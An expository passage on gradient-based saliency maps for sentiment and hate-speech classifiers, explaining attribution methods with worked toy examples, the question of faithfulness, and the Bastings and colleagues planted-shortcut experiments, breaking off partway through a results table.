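# Gradient-based saliency for sentiment and hate-speech classifiers: how it fails and what that means for audits

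## Text classifiers, gradients and saliency maps

A saliency map marks each word of a text with a colour or number to estimate how much that word mattered to a computer model's decision. The models discussed here are text classifiers, programs that assign a passage to one of a few classes. A sentiment classifier sorts film or product reviews into positive and negative. A hate-speech classifier, or the closely related toxicity classifier, estimates whether a comment is abusive, and websites use the estimate to hide comments or queue them for human moderators. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. Gradient-based saliency maps calculate their scores from the model's derivatives, which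 makes them quick to compute but easy to misread.

### From a sentence to a probability

To score the sentence "She is a Muslim baker.", a toxicity classifier first splits it into tokens, the units the model reads. These are probably the whole words and the full stop, plus a marker at each end, though rarer words are split into pieces. Each token is then mapped to an embedding, a vector of numbers from a table learned in training. In the base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, each vector has 768 numbers. The network's layers mix the vectors, so that the representation of "Muslim" comes to depend on the words around it, and the last layer produces the logit, a raw score for the class "toxic". The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the logit into a probability. A logit of −2.2 gives a probability of 0.10, and a logit of 0.4 gives 0.60. With a cut-off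 at 0.5, the classifier would flag the sentence only in the second case.

BERT is old but still in use. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied it alongside newer large language models such as Qwen3, which they prompted with a definition of hate speech, a text and a question about the text.

A harmless sentence can score 0.60 because classifiers tend to pick up the simplest association that predicts the labels. If most training comments that mention Muslims are attacks on them, the word itself becomes a predictor of toxicity. Borkan and colleagues give "gay" and "muslim" as examples of terms to which this has happened. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a good reason for it. Sentiment models also use shortcuts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings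 that BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

### What an audit looks for

An audit of a classifier is a systematic check, by its developers or outsiders, for errors that affect some social groups more than others and for decisions based on shortcuts. Borkan and colleagues audited two public toxicity models from the Perspective API, a service that scores comments. For one measure, they paired non-toxic comments that mention a given group with toxic comments from the rest of the data, and calculated how often the toxic comment received the higher score. A low rate means that the model is likely to flag harmless comments about the group as toxic.

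A substitution test works on single texts. Wang and colleagues define individual unfairness as the gap between the model's probability for a text and its average probability for the same text with other groups' terms substituted. If the text about the baker scores 0.60 when he is a Muslim, 0.20 when he is a Christian and 0.10 when he is a Jew (invented numbers), the average for the two substitutions is 0.15 and the individual unfairness of the original is 0.45.

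Both approaches require the auditor to decide beforehand which groups to examine, and the first also needs reliable labels. Neither is much use for finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Token-level explanations may help with this, since an auditor who reads a few hundred highlighted comments might notice that an identity term, a numeric rating or an actor's name is often highlighted. Similarly, in medicine, heatmaps over images helped reveal that some classifiers relied on marks doctors had left in the picture.

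### The gradient and the scores built on it

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $x$ is all the embeddings together, and $f(x)$ is the logit. If one number in $x_i$ increases by a tiny amount, the derivative is the resulting change in the logit divided by that amount. The gradient $g_i$ collects these derivatives for all $d$ numbers in the embedding. Because it is the slope at one point, it describes the effect of small changes to the embedding and may not match the effect of removing the word. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for every token in a single backward pass.

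That leaves $d$ numbers per token where a map needs one. The gradient norm takes the length of the gradient, in one of two versions:

$$\|g_i\|_1 = \sum_j |g_{ij}| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|g_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j g_{ij}^2}$$

It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that raises the logit from one that lowers it. The mean gradient, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_{ij}$, keeps the signs but lets positive and negative entries cancel. Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding:

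$$g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

Integrated gradients add a baseline $b$, a reference input that stands for absent information, such as a zero vector for each token. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from $b$ to $x$ and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$(x_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over tens or hundreds of steps approximates the integral. The token scores add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, a property called completeness.

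Occlusion replaces one token's embedding with the baseline, runs the model again and takes the difference, $f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = b_i)$. It needs no gradient, but it requires one extra run of the model per token.

These last three scores are closely related. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that occlusion with a zero baseline, like integrated gradients, equals the input times an average gradient. Occlusion averages over a path on which only the one feature changes, while integrated gradients averages over a path on which all features change together. Gradient × input uses the gradient at the input itself, without averaging. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so with a zero baseline all three scores are equal.

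### A linear classifier worked by hand

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads just two tokens, "great film", with embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 0.5), and computes the logit for "positive" as

$$f = (2,-1)\cdot x_1 + (3,-4)\cdot x_2 - 1 = 3 + 1 - 1 = 3$$

The probability is σ(3), about 0.95. The gradients of the logit are the weights. The table gives every score with a zero baseline, first for the logit and then for the probability.

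| Score | "great", logit | "film", logit | "great", probability | "film", probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 3 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 2.24 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mean gradient | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

For the logit, the bottom three rows give the same scores. Each row's scores sum to 4, the difference between the actual logit (3) and the logit at the zero baseline (−1). The gradient norm ranks the two words in the opposite order, and the mean gradient is negative for "film", although that word raised the logit. With a non-zero baseline, integrated gradients and occlusion would still match each other but would no longer match gradient × input.

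A simpler and common kind of linear classifier adds the token embeddings and applies one weight vector to the sum. Every token then has the same gradient, so the gradient norm gives "great", "film" and "the" the same score.

Even for a linear model, the plain gradient can be the wrong measure of how much each input contributed to the output, because it measures how the output would change if that input changed. Ancona and colleagues give an investment example in which capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and someone has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The coefficients, 1.05 and 10, show the investor where to put the next dollar. The products, \$105,000 and \$10,000, show where the final capital came from. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients a "local" attribution and the products a "global" one, but *Feature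 Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the two terms the other way round, so their meanings vary between papers.

The sigmoid is the only non-linear step in this model, yet it is enough to spread the three matching scores for "great" to 0.14, 0.51 and 0.45 in the probability columns. Interactions between words cause larger disagreements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the example of $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where neither input has any effect without the other. Integrated gradients from zero give each input half of the output of 1. Gradient × input and occlusion give each input 1, so their scores add up to twice the output. Phrases like "not good" pose the same problem of how to divide credit between words that act together.

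### From images to text

Gradient saliency maps came to language from image recognition. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the gradient of an image classifier's class score with respect to each pixel and displayed its magnitude, reasoning that large values mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. The paper based this on a linear model, where it defined a pixel's importance as the size of its weight. Importance in this sense is how much the score responds to a small change in the pixel. As evidence, the paper showed that the maps could locate objects. With no training on object positions, the method reached 46.4% error in a localisation contest whose winner, trained for the task, had 29.9%. This is a good result, but it tests whether the highlights fall on the object, which a person can see without knowing anything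 about the classifier. In the same year, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced occlusion, which covers regions of an image to check which parts of the scene matter.

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied gradient-based saliency to film reviews. Words can't be varied continuously like pixel brightness, so they differentiated with respect to the word's entry in the vocabulary, which yields the dot product of gradient and embedding, and ranked by its absolute value. A separate, simpler classifier given only the top fifth of each review's sentences got 82.84% of the labels right, against 83.04% on full reviews and 73.20% on randomly chosen sentences. The selected sentences clearly carried the sentiment, but the test doesn't show whether the original network relied on them, because it measured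 only the separate classifier's accuracy.

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reported an early failure. The paper used the absolute values of the gradient to map saliency in sentences such as "I hate the movie", where "hate" stood out as it should. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the map of a simple recurrent network put all the emphasis on the second clause. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so it must have used the first clause. The researchers attributed the failure to first derivatives being only a rough approximation in a highly non-linear model.

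Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, criticised gradient saliency for assuming a linear score and instead erased words, which is occlusion applied to text. Some words had negative importance, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where erasing it improved the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation, the flattening of a function as it nears its limit. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, even though only $x$ could have raised the output. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 attribute the full increase of 1 to $x$.

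### The datasets

Most of the experiments on text use one or more of six collections.

- SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with single sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average.
- IMDB has 50,000 labelled film reviews, roughly ten times as long as the SST-2 sentences.
- Wikipedia Toxicity goes back to the more than 100,000 human-labelled comments that Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon collected for *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia.
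- Civil Comments has nearly 2 million comments from independent English-language news sites, which *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) dates to 2015–2017; some 450,000 carry labels for the identities they mention.
- Jigsaw is a further set of comments with toxicity labels, named after the Google unit whose staff also worked on the two preceding collections.
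- HateXplain, by Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), has about 20,000 posts marked as hateful, offensive or normal, with the targeted community and the words on which the annotators based their decision.

The difference between toxicity detection and sentiment classification matters for highlighting because a single toxic phrase makes a whole comment toxic, while a film review is classified by its prevailing sentiment.

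HateXplain is still in use, for instance in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), but many of its labels are questionable. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a model contradicted the label in 597 of 1,922 test cases. Two researchers reread texts from those cases and found 335 of the labels problematic. That is 17% of the test sample, but it is not an error rate for the whole dataset, because they reviewed only disagreements.

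### One name, four methods

Bastings and colleagues open their paper with an SST-2 sentence containing the token "eastwood" and four saliency maps of one BERT model's prediction for it. The L2 gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence. Gradient × input gave it the lowest, as did LIME, which masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Integrated gradients put it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier has tied certain names to a label could find support in the gradient norm map and evidence against it in the gradient × input map.

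Part of the conflict arises because the gradient norm and gradient × input measure different things, as they did for "film" above. The norm has no sign, so a token can have the steepest gradient in the sentence and also the most negative gradient × input. The gap between gradient × input and integrated gradients is harder to explain, because both are signed, both are supposed to measure a contribution, and they would be identical on a linear model with a zero baseline. Such disagreement is not unusual. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The "eastwood" example can't show which of the four maps is right, because nobody knows how the model used the name. That is why Bastings and colleagues went on to plant their own shortcuts in the training data.

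## What it means for a token to drive a prediction

Whether the BERT model used the name "eastwood" depends on what "used" means. It could mean that the prediction would change if the name were removed, or that it would change if the name were replaced with a different one. The results can differ for the same word in the same text, so two saliency maps can conflict without either being wrong.

### Five meanings of "important"

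Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "I hate women" as hate speech. The word "women" could be important to that label in at least five ways:

- Sensitivity is how quickly the output changes when the embedding of "women" changes by a tiny amount. The gradient measures it.
- Share is the part of the gap between the sentence's output and a baseline's output that a method assigns to "women" when it divides the gap among the tokens. Integrated gradients calculates such a share.
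- The deletion effect is how far the output falls when someone removes or masks the word. Occlusion measures it.
- The substitution effect is how far the output moves when another word takes its place.
- Sufficiency is whether the word produces the label without help from the rest of the sentence.

Gradient × input is harder to classify because it uses the slope at a token's embedding to estimate the effect of deleting the token. It multiplies that slope by the full distance from the embedding to a zero vector, so the estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly over that distance.

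Sensitivity doesn't correspond to any edit a writer could make, because no other word has an embedding infinitesimally close to that of "women". Madsen, Ismail and colleagues object to gradient scores for this reason in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). A gradient predicts the effect of removing or replacing a word only if the model is roughly linear between the original and edited inputs, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this.

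The effect of replacing a word depends on the replacement. Changing "I hate women" to "I hate oranges" tests whether the prediction depends on a human target, and a good hate-speech classifier's output should change a lot. Changing it to "I hate men" tests whether the classifier treats groups alike, and the output should hardly change. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) use "I hate women" to argue that one importance score per word is not enough. For a perfect classifier, "women" would be fairly necessary to the hate-speech prediction, since abuse without a target group isn't hate speech, but not sufficient, since merely mentioning women is harmless.

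### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A saliency map of "I hate women" that highlights "hate" and "women" is plausible to anyone who knows what hate speech is, but it would be unfaithful to a classifier that flags every sentence containing "women" regardless of the verb. Auditors look for cases where the basis for a model's output differs from the reasons a person would give, so a method that always produced plausible maps would hide those cases.

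Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who believes the explanation given for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that people can't rate faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model worked wouldn't need one.

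Better user decisions don't show that a saliency map reflects the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust the punctuation maps and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever does the explaining, which makes pursuing it an ethical issue.

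Because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Madsen and colleagues offer a testable definition: scores are faithful with respect to a stated kind of intervention, such as masking a token, if they predict its effect within a set tolerance and training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. The same scores can therefore be faithful for small changes but not for deletions.

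### Two toy classifiers

Two small formulas are enough to pull the five notions apart. In the first, a comment contains two insults, $a$ and $b$, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the toxicity score is

$$f = \min(1, a+b)$$

The example is adapted from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), whose inputs were not insults. With both insults present, the sum is 2 but the output is capped at 1, so a slight change to either insult has no effect and both gradients are zero. The output stays at 1 if one insult is deleted and falls to 0 if both are. Integrated gradients raises both inputs from 0 to 1 together. The output rises until each input reaches one half and then stays flat, so each insult receives an attribution of 0.5.

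The second classifier multiplies an identity term $g$ by a hostile context $c$:

$$f = g \cdot c$$

This is the product from the previous section, where gradient × input gave each factor 1, for a total of 2 when the output was 1. If the context is neutral ($c = 0$), the output is 0, but the gradient for $c$ is still 1 because a slightly hostile context would raise the score. A gradient norm map of a harmless sentence about Muslims could therefore highlight the harmless words around the group's name.

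The table gives the scores for all five notions. For substitution, the new word has the value 0.4.

| Notion | One of two insults | Identity term, hostile context | Identity term, neutral context | The neutral context itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (gradient) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share (integrated gradients from zero) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitution | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
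| Output from the token alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient and occlusion maps would both be blank for the comment with two insults, even though the classifier flagged it only because of those insults. Toxicity classifiers are probably prone to this, since any toxic phrase after the first is redundant.

Integrated gradients avoids the blank map, but its scores are the same in the first two columns. A third classifier, $f = (a+b)/2$, also gets 0.5 for each token. Deleting one token leaves the first classifier's output unchanged, halves the averaging classifier's output and reduces the product's to zero. An auditor who sees only the two scores can't tell which of these would happen.

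The shares also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that for the product, a baseline that already contains the first factor, (1, 0), gives all the credit to the second. If the factors are an identity term and a hostile context, the term gets 0.5 when the baseline is an empty text and nothing when it is a neutral text about the same group. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the shares depend on the method, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3). Integrated gradients from zero assigns the whole output to $x_1$, although deleting $x_2$ would also reduce the output to zero. A method that averages over the orders in which the inputs can appear gives each input half, and they acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

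### Saturation and thresholds

Redundancy needs two tokens, but a single one can saturate a classifier. Sarpong and Commey use

$$f = 1 - e^{-5x}$$

at $x = 1$. Removing the feature lowers the output by 0.993, while the gradient there is only $5e^{-5}$, or 0.034. Gradient × input is also 0.034, so it understates the deletion effect by a factor of almost 30. Occlusion and integrated gradients both return 0.993. Occlusion therefore copes with a saturated token as long as no other token can take over its role.

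Gradients can also exaggerate an input's effect. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs nothing until its input reaches 10 and then rises with slope 1. At an input of 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but gradient × input is 10.1. At 9.9, both are zero. Two nearly identical texts on either side of such a threshold could therefore get very different saliency maps.

### Logits or probabilities

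The sigmoid saturates too, so it matters whether an auditor explains the logit or the probability. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

where $p$ is the probability and $f$ the logit. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.00091 at a logit of 7, a fall of roughly 275-fold.

Within one text, taking gradients of the probability instead of the logit shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking by gradient norm or gradient × input doesn't change. The occlusion ranking also stays the same, because the sigmoid always rises with the logit. The integrated gradients ranking may change, because the factor varies along the path.

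When scores are compared between texts, it matters whether they are computed on the logit or the probability. Suppose "Muslim" has a gradient × input of 2 on the logit in two comments, one borderline with a logit of 0 and one blatantly abusive with a logit of 7. Computed on the probability instead, the scores are 0.5 and 0.0018. An average of such probability scores over thousands of comments depends mostly on the borderline ones. If comments about one group tend to be borderline and comments about another tend to have extreme logits, the first group's name will look far more important even if both names affect the logit equally.

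Logits avoid this distortion, but the size of a drop in the logit doesn't show whether the decision changed. A drop from 7 to 5 lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.993, and the comment stays flagged. A drop from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27, which reverses the decision at a cut-off of 0.5. Logits are therefore better for pooling scores across texts, and probabilities are better for explaining the decision on a single text.

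Many classifiers compute a separate logit for each class and convert these to probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to all the logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss or its gradients. For instance, adding a term that grows with the word "baker" to both the toxic and non-toxic logits would leave every prediction unchanged, but a saliency map of the toxic logit would now highlight "baker". *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise describes models that are equivalent near a given input and have identical probability maps but very different logit maps.

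With two classes, the remedy is to explain the difference between the two logits, which cancels anything they share. With three, as in HateXplain's hateful, offensive and normal posts, the gradient of one class's probability mixes the gradients of all the logits:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i} = p_k\Big(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

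Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. Switching from logits to probabilities can then change the ranking even within a single text.

### Negation

In "not good", one word reverses the contribution of another. A minimal sentiment classifier for the phrase has $s = 1$ if "good" is present, $n = 1$ if "not" is present, and the score

$$f = s(1 - 2n)$$

A classifier scores "good" at 1, "not" at 0, and "not good" at −1. It handles the negation correctly, but attribution methods give different answers about whether "good" counts for or against a positive label.

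| Score | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −1 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0 | −1 |
| Deletion | −1 | −2 |
| Output from the token alone | 1 | 0 |

The −1 for "good" correctly measures the effect of deleting the word, because without it no criticism is left. But an auditor who sees "good" marked as negative could easily conclude that the model has learned the word wrongly.

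In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) studied how now-superseded language models handle negation inside words, such as "uninteresting" or "effortless". They computed integrated gradients for Flan-T5 as it judged the sentiment of single words. The scores were high for prefixes that turned a positive or neutral root negative. Flan-T5 also labelled too many neutral words negative, and they suspect this is mainly because the prefixes reverse a word's sentiment. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, and they cover only selected examples.

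When the task was instead to decide whether a word contained a negation, the maps showed no clear pattern, even though Flan-T5 got about 92% of the answers right. It was also right for 96% of 330 words that merely begin or end with the same letters as a negative affix, so it wasn't simply reacting to the letters. The model evidently recognised negation in a way the maps didn't show.

### Group names in hostile and neutral texts

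The product $g \cdot c$ describes a classifier for which a group's name matters only when the surrounding words are hostile. To find out how closely real classifiers resemble it, Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using labels for either hate speech or abuse in general. They then tested the classifiers on template sentences such as "These women disgust me so much."

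The study measured a word's necessity by replacing random sets of words that included it and recording how often the label changed. It measured the word's sufficiency by replacing sets that excluded it and recording how often the label stayed hateful. A language model trained on neutral comments supplied the replacements so that the altered sentences would read like normal text.

For one of the classifiers, "women" in that sentence had a necessity of 0.99 and "disgust" 0.96. When the sentence was about Muslims, "Muslims" had a necessity of 1 and "disgust" only 0.2. Sufficiency was 0.3 for "women" and 1 for "Muslims". The classifier needed both "women" and "disgust" to flag the sentence about women, but "Muslims" was enough by itself.

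The table gives averages over explicitly hateful sentences for some of the classifiers, alongside the proportion of neutral or positive sentences about the same group that those classifiers wrongly flagged. It also includes SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

| Training data and labels | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | Harmless sentences flagged |
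|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |

Necessity scores are nearly the same in the first two rows, although the classifier made 39 times as many errors on harmless sentences about Muslims. SHAP scores differ between these two rows but are almost the same in the last two, where the error rates are 78% and 22%. LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" an average score of about zero for a classifier that flagged 78% of harmless sentences about them.

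The success of sufficiency is less surprising given that it measures how the classifier reacts to the word in text generated by a model of neutral comments, which is close to counting false alarms directly. The experiment also covered only two groups and no gradient-based methods. Still, it shows that a name's importance in hateful sentences can be a poor guide to its effect in harmless ones.

### From "highlighted" to "used"

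If a saliency map of a flagged comment highlights "Muslim", an auditor might conclude that the classifier used the group's name and is therefore biased. That conclusion depends on five premises, each of which can be false.

1. The score refers to the output that matters. It may instead reflect something that all the logits share, with no effect on the prediction.
2. A high score means that the output would change substantially without the word. Just past a threshold, gradient × input was 10.1 for an output of 0.1.
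3. The effect belongs to the word itself. In "not good", the score of "good" is a product of the word next to it.
4. The word has the same effect in other texts. "Women" had a necessity of 0.82 in hateful sentences for a classifier that flagged only 2% of harmless ones.
5. Relying on the word is a fault. Hate speech needs a target group, so even a perfect classifier would react to "women" in "I hate women".

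The opposite inference, that a word without a highlight played no part, fails for the two insults and for Flan-T5's recognition of negation.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves open. They prove that gradients are not informative for arbitrary differentiable functions. Such a function can bend arbitrarily sharply right next to the input, so its value and slope there place no limit on what it does at any other point. Their proofs concern tabular data, but the same reasoning applies to embeddings, since replacing a word jumps to a different point.

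Gradients are informative if the function has low gradients and little curvature. If the curvature never exceeds $M$, a forecast from the slope over a distance $\delta$ is wrong by at most $M\delta^2/2$. For the saturated example above, $M$ is 25 between 0 and 1, so the bound for deleting the feature is 12.5, which is useless for an output that never exceeds 1. Auditors rarely know $M$ for a real classifier, and it would have to be small before they could learn much about deletion from a gradient.

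Integrated gradients, which uses slopes from a whole path, can also fail to show how a model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods whose scores add up to the change in output and which treat sums of models consistently, including integrated gradients and SHAP. For moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, these methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, for instance at identifying shortcuts. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in trained sentiment or hate-speech classifiers.

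### Correct for its own notion

A defender of saliency maps can reply that none of these scores is wrong. The gradient of zero for each insult correctly describes the effect of small changes, and 0.5 is a correct share relative to a baseline of zero. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) formalizes this reply by showing that eight popular methods, including gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME, all fit a linear model to the classifier. The methods differ in which inputs they use for the fit and how they measure its error. Plain gradients use inputs with vanishingly small random changes, while integrated gradients uses copies of the input scaled down towards zero.

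The reply is right, but it means a map can show which words mattered only for a particular kind of change to the input. Han and colleagues prove that for any explanation that fits well over one set of inputs, there is another set on which its error is at least as large as the gap between the classifier and the best linear model. That gap is zero only for a linear classifier. An auditor must therefore choose the relevant changes first and then look for a method that covers them. A moderator cannot use a score that is correct for infinitesimal changes to determine whether a comment would have stayed online without a certain word.

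Once the auditor has made that choice, a saliency map may be unnecessary. Bilodeau and colleagues find that running the model repeatedly can outperform many complex attribution methods when the task is concrete. Deleting each token of a 20-token sentence in turn takes 20 extra runs, and deleting every pair, which would expose the two insults, takes 190. Both numbers are within the range of 20 to 300 model calls that Sundararajan and colleagues give for integrated gradients. Long reviews make pairwise deletion impractical. Gaps or masks can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so Balkır and colleagues filled the gaps with fluent text.

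## Turning a gradient into one score per token

A token's gradient has hundreds of components, which a pooling rule reduces to the single number shown in a saliency map. Depending on the rule, a map can reveal a known shortcut in nearly every text or in fewer than half.

### Four rules applied to three tokens

Suppose a classifier uses four-component embeddings, and a text contains three tokens, A, B and C, with the invented gradients and embeddings below.

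| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −3, 2, −2) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, −3) |
| Embedding | (1, 1, −1, 0) | (2, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2, −2) |
| L1 norm | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| L2 norm | 5.10 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Gradient × input | −2 | 4 | 6 |

The four rules produce four different rankings. Each rule measures the effect of a different small change to the embedding:

- The L2 norm is the slope in the steepest direction. Moving A's embedding a distance of 0.1 in that direction changes the logit by about 0.51.
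- The L1 norm applies when every component may move separately by up to a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the logit can change by up to 1.0 for A. This rule favours gradients spread over many components, which is why B overtakes C.
- The mean describes what happens when all components increase by the same amount. For A, the increases and decreases in the logit cancel exactly, so the token with the steepest gradient gets a score of zero.
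- Gradient × input, which estimates the effect of deletion, predicts that removing A would raise the logit by 2.

Reversing every sign in A's gradient would leave its norms at 10 and 5.10 but change its gradient × input from −2 to 2. The mean also has a sign, but it is hard to interpret because it describes the effect of adding the same small number to every component, and there is usually no reason to care about that change.

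The individual components have no fixed meaning either. If the layer after the embeddings is a matrix multiplication, a developer could rotate all the embeddings and adjust the matrix to compensate without changing any predictions. The L2 norm and gradient × input would also stay the same, but the L1 norm and the mean could change, so they partly depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For example, rotating the two-component gradient (3, −3) by 90 degrees gives (3, 3), which raises the mean from 0 to 3.

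None of this shows which rule finds the tokens that a trained classifier relies on. Researchers can test that only on a classifier for which they already know which tokens it relies on.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues created such classifiers by adding artificial tokens to the training data. They took texts from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the tokens, whatever the text itself said. These synthetic examples made each dataset 20% larger. The tokens didn't occur in the original data, so nothing there could contradict the rule. The experiment used three types of shortcut:

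- **Single token:** the token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the label is 0 if "#0" comes before "#1" and 1 if it comes after.

The token-in-context shortcut resembles an identity term that affects a toxicity score only in a hostile context. The researchers modelled the ordered pair on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where neither number is enough without the other. For both shortcuts, they also put one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a model could not predict the label from one special token alone.

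They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, on SST-2, IMDB and Wikipedia Toxicity with each type of shortcut. Two checks established that the models had learned the shortcuts. The first required them to score close to 100% on test sets in which every text contained the shortcut, and the lowest accuracy was 99.7%. The second required models trained on the original data to do no better than chance on the same test sets, and they scored 50%, so the remaining words did not help predict these labels. Accuracy on the unmodified test data fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the models trained with shortcuts could still classify ordinary reviews and comments.

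The researchers then ranked the tokens of each synthetic text by saliency score. If $S(x)$ is the set of $k$ shortcut tokens in text $x$, and $\text{top}_r(x)$ is the set of the $r$ highest-scoring tokens, the precision for that text is

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap S(x)|}{k}$$

and the rank is the smallest $r$ for which $\text{top}_r(x)$ contains all of $S(x)$. Both are averaged over the test set. If a map places the two tokens of an ordered pair first and ninth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 9. The best possible rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

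### The best rule depends on the network

The table gives the precision of the gradient scores, computed on the logit. "Context" stands for token in context and "pair" for ordered pair.

| Model and score | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 pair | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB pair | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, L2 norm | .99 | .99 | 1.0 | .99 | .87 | .96 | .99 | .99 | 1.0 |
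| BERT, mean | .41 | .44 | .42 | .41 | .38 | .41 | .41 | .45 | .44 |
| BERT, gradient × input | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 | .41 | .43 | .47 |
| LSTM, L2 norm | .95 | .50 | .51 | 1.0 | .50 | .52 | .37 | .54 | .56 |
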